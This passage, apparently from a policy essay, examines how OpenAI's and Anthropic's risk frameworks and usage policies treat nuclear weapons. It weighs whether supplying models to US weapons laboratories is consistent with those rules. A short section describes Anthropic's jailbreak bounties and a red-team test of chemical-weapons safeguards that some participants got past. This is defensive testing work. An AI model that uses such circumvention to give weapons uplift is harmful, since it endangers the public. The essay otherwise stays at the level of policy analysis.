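OpenAI replaced the framework on 15 April 2025, less than three months after announcing its agreement with Los Alamos. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new group called Research Categories, for risks that OpenAI intends to study but does not yet measure against a threshold.

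The nuclear category covers a model's ability to enable or significantly accelerate the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, "while remaining undetected". OpenAI doesn't say who has to remain undetected, though it presumably means the people seeking the weapon. The phrase fits a terrorist group or a secret state programme much better than it fits a state that builds nuclear weapons openly, such as the United States.

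OpenAI gave several reasons for the move. Basic information about weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified. Building one also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI also wrote that, because of the legal controls, nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context".

Physical barriers make a nuclear attack less likely, which is a good reason to worry more about biology. The last reason, secrecy, makes the risk harder for OpenAI to measure but does not reduce it. OpenAI could ask NNSA to measure it, as Anthropic did. OpenAI said it would engage with "US national security stakeholders" on how to assess the risk, but it did not commit to government tests before each release.

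OpenAI now sets a threshold for a risk only if it meets five criteria, which are based partly on a framework from Meta. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI didn't say which criteria nuclear weapons fail to meet. They clearly meet the one for severity, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Judging by its explanation, the main problem seems to be measurability, though OpenAI may also doubt that a model could get anyone past the physical barriers.

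OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches the High level for biological weapons. For nuclear weapons, it sets no level at which OpenAI must hold back a release. It lists only a "potential response", which is to strengthen safeguards and consider further action in consultation with the US government. OpenAI did commit to improving its understanding of the threat, developing better ways to measure it, and publishing summaries of its findings "where feasible".

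The change didn't mean ChatGPT would start answering questions about bomb design. OpenAI said it still builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk weapons requests, and tests how well the models refuse them.

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own group, similarly wrote that physical barriers and mature security practices substantially reduce the risks AI poses to nuclear materials and facilities. It still thought companies needed to assess those risks before they became serious.

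#### What OpenAI published in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's AI Act. When OpenAI (2026) released the document on 28 May, it said its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new document appears to cover nuclear weapons again. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks among the risks OpenAI assesses, including help with designing, acquiring or using such weapons. It also covers smaller disasters, since a risk qualifies if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

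But the document sorts models into three tiers of CBRN ability, and only the lowest could apply to nuclear weapons. Models in that tier offer little more than public information does, or give experts minor help. Tier 2 covers models that help novices create "known biological or chemical threats". Tier 3 covers models that help experts develop a highly dangerous novel threat (the document's example is a biological agent), or that can be connected to equipment to make a biological threat without human help. OpenAI repeats its 2025 explanation of why nuclear weapons are hard to study and promises more research.

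A model that gave a novice substantial help with a nuclear weapon but none with a biological one would be too capable for Tier 1 and wouldn't fit the definition of Tier 2. OpenAI could still hold it back under a general rule against deploying models whose remaining risks are unacceptable. But OpenAI hasn't described what nuclear weapons ability would make a risk unacceptable, so outsiders can't check whether it has followed the rule.

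In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *The Free Press Journal*, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, linked the rewrite to models approaching or crossing the thresholds in the framework, which partly dates from 2023. The immediate concern was cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new model, Astra, had come near the Critical level for cyberattacks.

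No revised version appears to be public, so the 2025 framework is still the best guide to OpenAI's position on nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designated Astra the company's first model at the Critical cyber level and linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. The framework said OpenAI expected to update it before any model became that capable. A new version could restore a nuclear threshold, but nothing OpenAI has said about the rewrite suggests that it will.

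### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's two former CBRN thresholds distinguished between users more sharply than OpenAI's did. The lower one, CBRN-3, covered models that could significantly help people with "basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. CBRN-4 covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Both thresholds included nuclear weapons by definition.

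If a model crossed CBRN-3, or Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had, the company had to apply protections called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes them. Some classifiers block dangerous answers in real time, while slower and more powerful ones search for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic also paid outsiders up to $26,000 for a jailbreak that worked on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

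Anthropic interpreted this standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to a weapon. It acknowledged that protection was weaker against routes to CBRN weapons that it hadn't focused on. The public version of the report omits information that could help attackers, so outsiders can't tell whether the main routes included a nuclear one.

The large public test that Anthropic described was about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions, only four got answers to all eight. This result is encouraging for chemical weapons but provides little evidence about nuclear ones. A threshold can name nuclear weapons even if most of the resulting work is about something else.

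Anthropic also let some customers use models without the blocking classifiers, if they had a legitimate business need and passed a manual check. A government laboratory could plausibly qualify. But the exemption didn't permit customers to develop weapons, since Anthropic checked, among other things, whether they complied with its policies.

#### The policy of 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, Anthropic dropped a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI, and the new policy relies more on voluntary restraint. The centre, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from AI, criticised the change and reported the company's argument that if Anthropic alone kept stricter commitments, it would fall behind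 its competitors without doing much to reduce the overall risk.

Anthropic has also changed the names of its thresholds. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still used CBRN-4, but later cards that year use levels called CB-1 and CB-2, which drop the initials for radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic therefore no longer appears to have a threshold for nuclear weapons. Its policy could still include a nuclear commitment elsewhere, and the company could act on a warning from NNSA without a numbered level.

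The Center for AI Safety wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked robust commitments against releasing models they judged highly dangerous. Whether that is right depends partly on what counts as robust. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level without sufficient safeguards. But it may relax those safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. The promise also doesn't cover nuclear weapons, for which OpenAI has no High level.

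The table compares the thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic have applied, or once applied, to nuclear weapons.

| Rule | Is nuclear covered? | Users described | Is any state exempt? | What crossing the limit triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes, on a scale shared with other CBRN weapons | Experts, people with basic training, anyone | No | No deployment above Medium and no further development above High, after safeguards |
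| OpenAI, April 2025 | As a research category with no levels | Not specified, but the threat must remain "undetected" | Not by name | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |
| OpenAI, May 2026 (legal framework) | Listed as a risk, but the upper tiers describe chemical and biological threats | Novices and experts | No | No specific nuclear trigger; a general rule against unacceptable risk |
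| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Yes | Individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds | No | AI Safety Level 3 protections |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Yes | Moderately resourced state programmes | Not by name | Stronger protections |

### What customers may do

The usage policies matter more because OpenAI has no firm nuclear threshold and Anthropic apparently has none either. OpenAI has changed its policy several times. According to The Washington Times (2024), the company banned military use and weapons development until January 2024, when it removed those bans. OpenAI said at the time that it had wanted to make the rules clearer, that its policy still did not allow people to use its tools to "develop weapons", and that some national security uses fitted its mission.

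OpenAI reportedly removed a weapons ban but insisted that it still had one. The simplest explanation is that it deleted the separate prohibitions but still treated weapons development as forbidden under a broader rule against causing harm. Military customers could then use its models for other purposes, such as cybersecurity.

Later that year, before the Los Alamos agreement, OpenAI wrote that it saw opportunities to work more closely with the national laboratories, building on its biology research with Los Alamos. It described its approach to national security partnerships as "careful" and "measured".

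OpenAI updated its usage policy again on 29 January 2025, the day before it announced that agreement. In its list of changes, OpenAI described the update only as clarifying prohibitions under applicable laws, which gives no reason to connect it to the agreement.

#### The ban and the exceptions

By October 2025, OpenAI's weapons ban was explicit again. Its *Usage policies* (2025) and *Usage policies* (2026), the latter of which took effect on 20 November 2026, both forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (the E stands for explosives). The ban has no exception for the United States or any other recognized nuclear-weapon state.

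The 2026 policy separately forbids using OpenAI's services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". A government customer whose work involves weapons therefore seems to face both restrictions. OpenAI doesn't say whether approval for national security work would also lift the weapons ban or whether the customer would need a separate exception.

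OpenAI says it may give particular partners "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions", and gives national security as its example of where it might do so. In deciding, it considers who the partner is, what the partner wants to do, what safeguards apply and what the partner promises about compliance. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, and may require written terms.

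OpenAI doesn't say which "certain restrictions" it is willing to waive or which it would never waive, so the weapons ban could be in either group. It does set some limits for national security customers, but none of them would stop a laboratory from designing a warhead. These customers must preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and may not use OpenAI's tools for mass domestic surveillance or to evade the law or oversight.

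The policy refers customers to the principles for national security partnerships that OpenAI published in July 2026. In them, OpenAI wrote that "accountable democratic institutions" should decide how governments use AI, instead of regimes that don't answer to their people. This contrast between democracies and other governments is the closest the company comes to explaining why it might help one state's arsenal and refuse another's. But it differs from the distinction in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is between nuclear-weapon states and all others.

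OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon shows that a developer's terms for a government customer can be much broader than its published policy. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause allowing use "for all lawful purposes", subject to the company's red lines. But NNSA is not a party to that contract.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 was also about exceptions for a government customer. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic insisted on restricting two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither restriction concerns the design or maintenance of nuclear weapons.

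### The rules applied to three cases

#### A student asks for a bomb design

A student who asks ChatGPT for a working design to build a bomb clearly breaks OpenAI's ban on weapons development. OpenAI's models should refuse, and the company can withdraw the student's access.

The rules are less clear if the student only wants to understand how such a weapon works. OpenAI forbids using its services *for* weapons development, which suggests that purpose matters, but its safeguards have to assess the request without being certain of its purpose. The rule doesn't distinguish between a general explanation of implosion and a detailed design. A student who is only checking whether the model will refuse may also break a rule, because OpenAI separately forbids "unsolicited safety testing".

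The thresholds depend on how much a model could help someone with basic training. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model would have rated High if it enabled someone who had taken an introductory course to create a nuclear threat. Under Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, significant help to the same person would have led to stronger protections. Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a description of the nuclear risk but no risk level that covers this case. A formal threshold still covers help to a similarly trained person seeking a biological weapon.

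#### A foreign state runs a weapons programme

OpenAI's usage policy also bars foreign weapons programmes from using its models, because it prohibits both weapons development and unapproved national security uses. A foreign government could in theory apply for an exception, since OpenAI doesn't limit these to American partners. OpenAI's stated preference for democracies would count against some applicants, but not obviously against Britain or France, and the policy leaves open whether a warhead designer in either country could qualify. National law might prevent such a deal even if OpenAI approved it, and the company says its rules don't replace legal requirements.

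Anthropic's CBRN-4 addressed this case most directly, because it named state programmes. But "moderately resourced" seems to describe a state with a limited budget and some trained staff, so it doesn't clearly cover Russia or China, which have large, experienced weapons establishments. Anthropic may have thought a model would add less to what those states could already do.

Whether a nuclear weapons programme fits the nuclear category in OpenAI's 2025 framework depends on secrecy, because the category's description uses the word "undetected". A hidden programme that used a model to get a bomb sooner would fit well. An announced programme might not, though its weapons could be just as dangerous. It could still fit if "undetected" refers to the programme's use of the model rather than to the programme itself.

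#### A Los Alamos engineer improves a warhead

OpenAI's usage policy forbids weapons development unless the company has made an exception, and on an ordinary reading that includes improving the design of a warhead. OpenAI's 2025 agreement shows that it has approved some national security work at Los Alamos, but it is not publicly known whether that approval covers warhead design.

Much of the engineer's work might be harder to classify. OpenAI bans the "development, procurement, or use" of weapons but doesn't mention maintaining them. Studying how plutonium ages in an existing warhead could count as maintenance, while using the results to design a replacement part looks more like development. OpenAI doesn't define "development" precisely enough to tell whether it covers either activity, or work on a test vehicle without a warhead, such as Aires Tide.

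It is also unclear whether the policy applies at Los Alamos. OpenAI addresses it to people who use its "services", which clearly include ChatGPT but may not include the laboratory's own copy of o3, which runs on a government computer. OpenAI's contract with the laboratory may incorporate the usage policy, replace it or add to it.

The thresholds barely apply to an American warhead designer, who isn't a novice or part of a moderately resourced state programme, and isn't trying to keep the existence of the US arsenal secret. OpenAI doesn't define "nuclear threat", so it is unclear whether the term includes a weapon held by the US government. Under its framework, restricting access to trusted people is one possible safeguard, which a laboratory with security-cleared staff might satisfy.

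The 2025 framework can also require a new assessment when OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys a model, for example by releasing its weights. According to Vox, OpenAI delivered o3's weights to Los Alamos in May 2025, a month after the framework took effect. The framework doesn't specify whether giving weights to one closed laboratory counts as releasing them, and OpenAI hasn't published an assessment of that delivery.

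If o3 solved a hard problem in warhead design for the engineer, that would be evidence of an ability that a less trustworthy user might also draw on if the public version's safeguards failed. OpenAI's framework allows the company to consider evidence from experts and the US government when it assesses a model, but does not explain how a discovery made on a classified computer would reach the people who decide whether to release the next model.

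## Whether helping the US nuclear weapons establishment is consistent with those rules

OpenAI's usage policy bans weapons development but lets the company make exceptions. If OpenAI gave Los Alamos an exception that covers warheads, an engineer there could use o3 on a warhead without breaking any rule. But OpenAI could make an exception for anyone, so following the rules would show little about whether the work is consistent with the reasons for the ban. It is harder to judge whether those reasons are compatible with letting the US government do what other customers may not.

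Hardly anyone has argued about this directly. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a defence of helping to design warheads, and the disarmament groups that worry about AI in nuclear weapons work have said little about the companies' rules. Most of the arguments have to be pieced together from what officials, scholars and campaigners say about related questions, and a few seem to have no public advocate.

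### Arguments that the work fits the rules

#### The United States already has nuclear weapons

The rules may be meant to keep nuclear weapons from new owners. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes NNSA's tests as a way to assess "nuclear proliferation risks", and the company's old thresholds concerned people with basic training and states with moderate resources. The United States has had nuclear weapons since 1945, so a model that helps Los Alamos doesn't give another government the power to start a nuclear war. No developer seems to have offered this as its reason for working with a weapons laboratory, but it would explain how Anthropic can both screen the public's conversations for signs of bomb-making and supply Claude to Livermore.

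The idea that these rules are meant only to stop weapons from spreading to new owners explains OpenAI's usage policy less well. Besides nuclear weapons, the policy also bans developing conventional weapons, which nearly every state already has. OpenAI seems to have had a broader aim, such as keeping its models from helping to make weapons without its approval.

States that already have nuclear weapons are also a large part of the danger. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) argued that the risk of nuclear war is greater than at any time since the Cold War ended, mostly for reasons that concern the nine states that have the bomb. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that promotes arms control and disarmament. If he is right, someone who supports the companies' rules to prevent nuclear war has to ask whether a given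 kind of help makes war less likely, whoever receives it.

#### An elected government has the authority

A company isn't being inconsistent if it sells explosives to the army but refuses to sell them to a stranger, because the army acts under law and answers to an elected government. OpenAI comes closest to making this argument about AI. In 2025 it called it "critical" to support the laboratories' nuclear security work as part of its commitment to national security, and in 2026 it wrote that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI.

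This is a good reason to treat Los Alamos differently from an anonymous user. But neither company thinks a lawful request from the government is always enough. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon includes red lines in addition to the law's limits, and Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over two uses that Anthropic wouldn't allow. A company that rules out some government uses can't defend helping with warhead design just by pointing out that the government is entitled to do it.

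The United States also has an obligation under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. According to Kimball, the treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, after the five recognized nuclear-weapon states forced out every passage that would have committed them to begin negotiations. A company that relies on the lawfulness of the US arsenal should care about this, but it isn't decisive, because the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and doesn't expressly forbid a state from maintaining or modernizing its weapons in the meantime.

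Oliver Meier objects more generally to companies deferring to others. In European Leadership Network's *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (2026), he criticised Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's reply to a papal encyclical on AI. Olah had said that commercial and political incentives sometimes conflict with doing the right thing, and that people outside those incentives should insist on it. Meier thought this was how scientists excuse themselves from the consequences of their work. Neither man was discussing the weapons laboratories, but the criticism applies there too, since OpenAI chose to supply Los Alamos and nobody is known to have ordered it to. But Meier wants governments to regulate AI companies, so he doesn't want the companies to make the final decision either.

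#### Better stewardship could lower the risk

Officials at Los Alamos tend to argue that if the country has nuclear weapons, those weapons should work as intended. "We build them not to do something stupid," Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director of weapons, told Vox. Mike Lang, who runs its National Security AI Office, said scientists could use AI to look for a high explosive that doesn't go off when dropped, or one made without toxic chemicals. They could also use it to make components cheaper and easier to manufacture.

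The first two of Lang's examples are hard to object to. Even a person who wants to abolish nuclear weapons should prefer that they not explode by accident before they are dismantled. Cheaper manufacture is different because it makes a larger arsenal more affordable. Whether that lowers the risk of war depends on whether more or newer American weapons deter attacks.

Some support for working with industry comes from outside the weapons establishment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, concluded that nuclear modernisation should concentrate on innovation instead of replacing Cold War systems with new versions. It recommended that Congress create ways to bring in commercial innovators who could help manage the risks of new technology. This recommendation supports cooperation in general, which falls short of supporting AI-designed warheads.

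AI could also make the work less safe. Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that monitors Livermore, worries that a model might miss a hazard or rely on outdated records when summarising a safety requirement, leaving workers who handle radioactive material or explosives with too little protection. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a related argument about military systems in general. It criticises weakened risk thresholds and warns of a "race to the bottom" in how governments and developers evaluate large models for national security work. It argues that these models should have to meet the same established standards as other safety-critical systems. No measured results from o3 on Venado are public, so outsiders can't tell whether the safety benefits Lang hopes for outweigh the new risks.

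#### Only the weapons laboratories can judge nuclear danger

Anthropic works with NNSA because it can't lawfully check its model's answers about nuclear weapons on its own, which is a strong reason. OpenAI has had similar help with other risks. Los Alamos National Laboratory said in 2025 that it had worked with OpenAI on projects that improved AI safety and assessed o1's reasoning abilities.

But this only justifies NNSA helping AI developers test their models, not the developers helping with nuclear weapons work. NNSA's specialists can test Claude for dangerous knowledge without anybody at Livermore using Claude to design a warhead, and the official who spoke for the tests worked on counterterrorism. Supplying models for weapons work might earn the goodwill that keeps the testing going, but no company has publicly made that argument, and there is no sign that NNSA makes the testing conditional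 on receiving models.

### Arguments that it doesn't

#### It is uplift to a state weapons programme

The definition of uplift does not specify who owns the weapon. If o3 shortens the time needed to design an American warhead, it gives uplift to a state nuclear weapons programme, and the company seems to be deliberately providing uplift that it considers dangerous enough to need a threshold.

No critic is known to have made exactly this argument. Tri-Valley CAREs comes close. It is concerned that AI will let the weapons complex move faster while public oversight stays the same or gets harder, but it doesn't mention the developers' rules.

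The argument that this work breaks the thresholds fails, because they require safeguards but don't rule out anyone benefiting. The argument that it breaks the usage policies is stronger, because those policies ban the activity itself. OpenAI would have to explain why speeding up a weapons programme is bad when a customer does it without permission but acceptable when Los Alamos does it with permission. OpenAI could say that it trusts the US government with these weapons, but that is a political judgement, and the company hasn't stated it so plainly.

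#### It may provoke rivals

Disarmament groups worry mostly about vertical proliferation. Kimball says a qualitative arms race, a race for better weapons rather than more of them, is already under way. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in early 2026. The Nobel laureates he was addressing issued the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which calls for urgent good-faith negotiations on disarmament. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, the declaration also urged states to halt "renewed arms racing". An AI model that helps the United States produce new warheads sooner would work against these goals.

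Williams, who expects that producing new weapons quickly will discourage rivals, rejects the comparison with the Cold War. He writes that the United States is in a "capabilities race", centred on science and manufacturing, rather than an arms race with Russia or China.

This distinction would be more reassuring if rivals could verify it. Writing about agreements to limit military AI, the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that satellites can watch a country build missile silos or submarines, but AI work goes on indoors, and even an inspector standing beside a computer can't easily tell what it is for. This counts against Williams, because a Russian or Chinese planner can't check whether Los Alamos is making old warheads safer or designing new ones, and planners in that position often assume the worst.

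The effect could still be small. Design is only one limit on how fast the United States can field new warheads, and NNSA still has to make the plutonium pits. As a first step, Kimball proposes a freeze on strategic launchers. He says Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 and China has about 550, including empty silos. Faster warhead design wouldn't change those numbers or make such a freeze harder to verify.

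In the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a group of non-governmental organisations argues that a test ban directly limits every party's ability to develop new or more advanced weapons. If AI and simulation let designers do without tests, a ban would limit them less. But good simulations also give a government less reason to resume testing. A campaigner could therefore reasonably support AI that helps the laboratories confirm that old warheads still work, but oppose AI that helps them gain confidence in new ones, even if both uses involved the same model and code.

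#### An unstated exemption depends on nationality

OpenAI's ban on weapons development is worded as if it applies to everyone. If the company quietly exempts Los Alamos, whether someone may use its models to improve a warhead depends on which government employs them. No one seems to be making this argument publicly, but it is probably the most direct challenge to the rules' consistency.

One way to test the exemption is to write it as a general rule, but neither of two possible versions matches what OpenAI seems to be doing. An exemption for recognized nuclear-weapon states would cover Russia and China, which OpenAI surely doesn't intend. An exemption for democracies would cover India, which never joined the treaty, and any democracy seeking its first nuclear weapon.

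Combining the two works better. A company could say that it will consider helping with the arsenals of democracies that the treaty recognizes, currently the United States, Britain and France. People might disagree with that rule, but it is a principle rather than just a preference for the company's home country. OpenAI's usage policy doesn't rule out British or French applicants, so the company may already hold a similar view. An American company also has practical reasons to treat the US government differently, since it is subject to US law and can more easily check who is asking. The objection is therefore a fair criticism of OpenAI's silence, but it doesn't show that a fair exemption is impossible.

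#### Other countries' developers can claim the same exemption

If OpenAI defended its work by saying that a company may help its own lawful government, developers in China, Pakistan or North Korea could defend work on their own governments' weapons programmes in the same way. American companies and officials would then find it awkward to complain. No one is known to have made this argument either.

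The drawback is real but probably modest. No weapons programme is known to have held back because of an American company's usage policy, and rival states don't need American permission. Pan and Cheng (2025) point out in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that DeepSeek, a strong Chinese model, is cheap to train and that anyone can run and modify it on their own hardware. A foreign weapons laboratory can therefore already run a language model on a closed network.

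Some proposals avoid the problem by recommending the same measures for every state. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for reviews of AI in nuclear systems in every country that has nuclear weapons. A developer could similarly publish conditions it would want any company to follow when helping any arsenal, such as no work on new warhead types. It would then at least have a standard to which it could hold foreign competitors.

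### Whether faster work at Los Alamos shows that public models are dangerous

Helping the laboratories might conflict with the rules in another way. If a model greatly speeds up the work of the world's best weapon designers, the version that millions of people use may be too dangerous to release. A developer could not then claim both that its models are valuable for weapons work and that they add little to the nuclear threat. Nobody seems to have made this argument in full, but it is natural enough to deserve a careful answer.

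Williams writes that people can't simply command AI to design a nuclear weapon "and expect to get anything useful out of it", and adds that the model on the laboratories' classified computers supplies its outputs only to the US government. That restriction keeps the public from reading o3's outputs to a scientist at Los Alamos, but it doesn't show what people would get from the public version, which depends on how much of the result comes from the model.

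#### Three sources of a speed-up

When a laboratory uses a model to design something faster, the gain in speed also depends on classified data and simulation codes, and on the expertise of the people using them.

The data and codes may matter a great deal. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* explains that the laboratories' supercomputers can generate data that has never existed before, by simulating nuclear reactions, decaying materials and the effects of weapons in fine detail. AI can help to design these simulations, but running them still takes the laboratories' specialised machines. Khlaaf thinks a language model is only as good as its training data. If she is right, o3's usefulness on classified problems comes mostly from what scientists give it, which the public doesn't have.

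Experts are also better at using a model's answers. Lin notes that people can recognise bad outputs only if they can check them against the truth. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *AI Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes how the historian Alex Wellerstein asked ChatGPT and Gemini to design nuclear weapons and got garbled results, though Gemini's version of Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, was closer than the rest. Wellerstein could see what was wrong because he has studied these weapons for years. His tests were informal and used older models, so they are weak evidence about what models can do in 2026, but they illustrate why a wrong answer is a bigger problem for a novice than for an expert.

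Aires Tide is the only public example of a speed-up. NNSA credited that speed-up to AI, supercomputers and 3D printing together, so the example doesn't show how much each contributed.

#### A 12-month task cut to eight

Suppose a team of experienced designers needs 12 months to design a warhead component, and a language model cuts that to eight months.

| Stage | Months without the model | Months with the model |
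|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging simulation inputs | 4 | 1 |
| Running the simulations | 3 | 3 |
| Analysing results and comparing them with old tests | 3 | 2 |
| Review by other experts | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **12** | **8** |

The team saves four months, a third of its time. It saves three of those months on preparing inputs for a classified simulation code and the fourth on comparing the output with classified test records.

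Novices using the same model without access to the laboratory have no simulation code to write inputs for, no test records, and nobody to tell them when they have made a mistake. For them, uplift means a better chance of succeeding at all, rather than a cut from 12 months to eight, because they would never have finished without the model.

Suppose a group has a 1 percent chance of producing a workable weapon design on its own. If the model is mainly good at the laboratory's codes, that chance stays at about 1 percent. If the model can also explain how the parts of a weapon fit together and correct the group's errors, the chance might rise to 10 percent. The designers at Los Alamos could save four months in either case, so knowing how much time they saved isn't enough to tell how much the model would help the group.

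A laboratory that measured only its own productivity could also wrongly conclude that a model was harmless. A model that could teach weapon physics to beginners might save the laboratory's designers no time, since they already know the physics.

Making a weapon also takes more than a workable design. *Revolution or Evolution* (Zarka, 2026) notes that weapons of mass destruction have traditionally depended on physical materials and specialised facilities as well as human expertise. If the novices had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the nuclear material, with or without the model, their overall chance would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. This is still a tenfold increase, and worth taking seriously given what a nuclear explosion does to a city, but it is very different from what "a third faster" suggests.

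#### What would be better evidence

A speed-up is some evidence that a model is dangerous, because it shows that the model can do some of the technical work. A model that couldn't help experts at all would be less worrying. But a harmless model could easily produce a speed-up too.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the public model could seriously help a novice group. They expect a model that dangerous to speed up work at Los Alamos with 80 percent probability, and a harmless one with 60 percent probability, because debugging code is useful either way. If they learn of a speed-up, they should raise their estimate from 5 percent to about 7 percent. Suppose they learn instead that the model worked out a correct and important classified detail using only public information. If they gave this a 50 percent probability for a dangerous model and 1 percent for a harmless one,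 their estimate should rise from 5 percent to about 72 percent. The numbers are made up, but almost any reasonable ones would show the same contrast.

Lin might doubt that the second result could happen, since he argues that machine learning reorganises what is already known and can't create new facts from nothing. But that limit may not offer much protection, because the Princeton student whose bomb design the government classified in the 1970s was also reorganising what was already known.

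The laboratories could separate the three sources with an experiment. They would give similar tasks to eight types of team, which would differ in whether they had the model, whether they had classified data and codes, and whether they were experienced designers or recent physics graduates. For public safety, the most important comparison is between graduates with the model and graduates without it, when both have only public data. Los Alamos National Laboratory has experience with this type of research from its biology work with OpenAI. The results of a nuclear version would probably be classified, but a developer could still learn whether there was a problem.

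The best reply to this argument is that models may not need expert users for much longer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), Allison and Herzog write that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design a bomb and hide the programme. They simulate futures ranging from one in which the technologies that help proliferators level off to one in which they grow almost exponentially and remove key obstacles. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and in most of them nuclear material remains difficult to get to some degree. But if a model can supply an expert's judgement as well as an assistant's labour, it will do so wherever someone runs it. A developer watching for danger should therefore pay more attention to how little expertise the model's users needed than to how many months Los Alamos saves.

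For now, a company can say without contradicting itself that its model is very useful at Los Alamos but adds little to what a terrorist could do. The first claim doesn't imply the second, which would need separate tests to support it.

### How the answer differs by use

#### General science and office work

Using Claude to write a grant report or plan a fusion experiment isn't weapons development in any ordinary sense. Lin gives the example of word processors that suggest the end of a sentence. People in every nuclear command presumably use them, and nobody objects.

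Tri-Valley CAREs thinks the line is less clear. It points out that about 89 percent of Livermore's requested budget for 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities, and infers that the laboratory's AI work is mostly related to weapons too. That doesn't quite follow, because the laboratory's AI work may not be divided the same way as its budget. The group's better point is that basic research can strengthen the same staff, computers and models that weapons programmes rely on. This is true, but it would also be an argument against selling Livermore electricity. A company that objected to any indirect help would have to avoid the laboratory altogether, and neither OpenAI's rules nor Anthropic's require that.

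Bahrad Sokhansanj told Scientific American that faster research could also produce harmful discoveries, such as a route to a biological weapon. He suggested spending some of the Genesis Mission's resources on countermeasures and on keeping hackers out. The companies' rules on biology already address the risk of biological weapons, whichever laboratory does the work.

#### Nonproliferation and emergency response

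Helping the laboratories fits the rules best in detection work, such as finding a secret enrichment plant or a stolen radioactive source, because this work serves the same purpose as the companies' own safeguards. Pan and Cheng argue that language models can help reduce the risks of weapons of mass destruction, even though the same models could help a non-state group.

Refusing to help may even do harm. Allison and Herzog treat proliferation as a contest between technologies that help a state build weapons and technologies that help others detect them. If the first kind improves faster, a covert programme becomes more likely to succeed. AI developers are improving the technologies that help states build weapons, whether they want to or not, so they have a reason to help with detection.

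The main exception is nuclear forensics, because it informs decisions about retaliation and a model used for it might be wrong. That objection is unrelated to a ban on developing weapons, and a company could address it by requiring good tests and human review.

#### Stockpile stewardship

Stewardship is harder to classify under the usage policy, because the policy doesn't mention maintenance and the same work can serve old and new warheads. The plutonium research that Defense Daily described is a good candidate for an exception because it helps keep existing weapons safe and may reduce the pressure to resume explosive tests.

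Lin considers a use of AI low-risk if the consequences are small, a human has time to review the result, there are clear ways to tell whether the answer is right, and a failure can be contained. Research on ageing plutonium leaves years for review, and scientists can check many predictions against measurements. But a wrong answer could have large consequences, since the government might keep a faulty warhead in service or replace a sound one. On balance, using AI for this research is probably safer than most military uses of AI.

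The digitised archive of old tests weakens the case, because designers of new warheads could also use what is found in it. "No doubt there's interesting stuff in there they haven't found," Lin told Scientific American. A company that approved only stewardship would need to know which questions people were asking, and it can't easily find that out on a closed network.

#### Designing and producing new weapons

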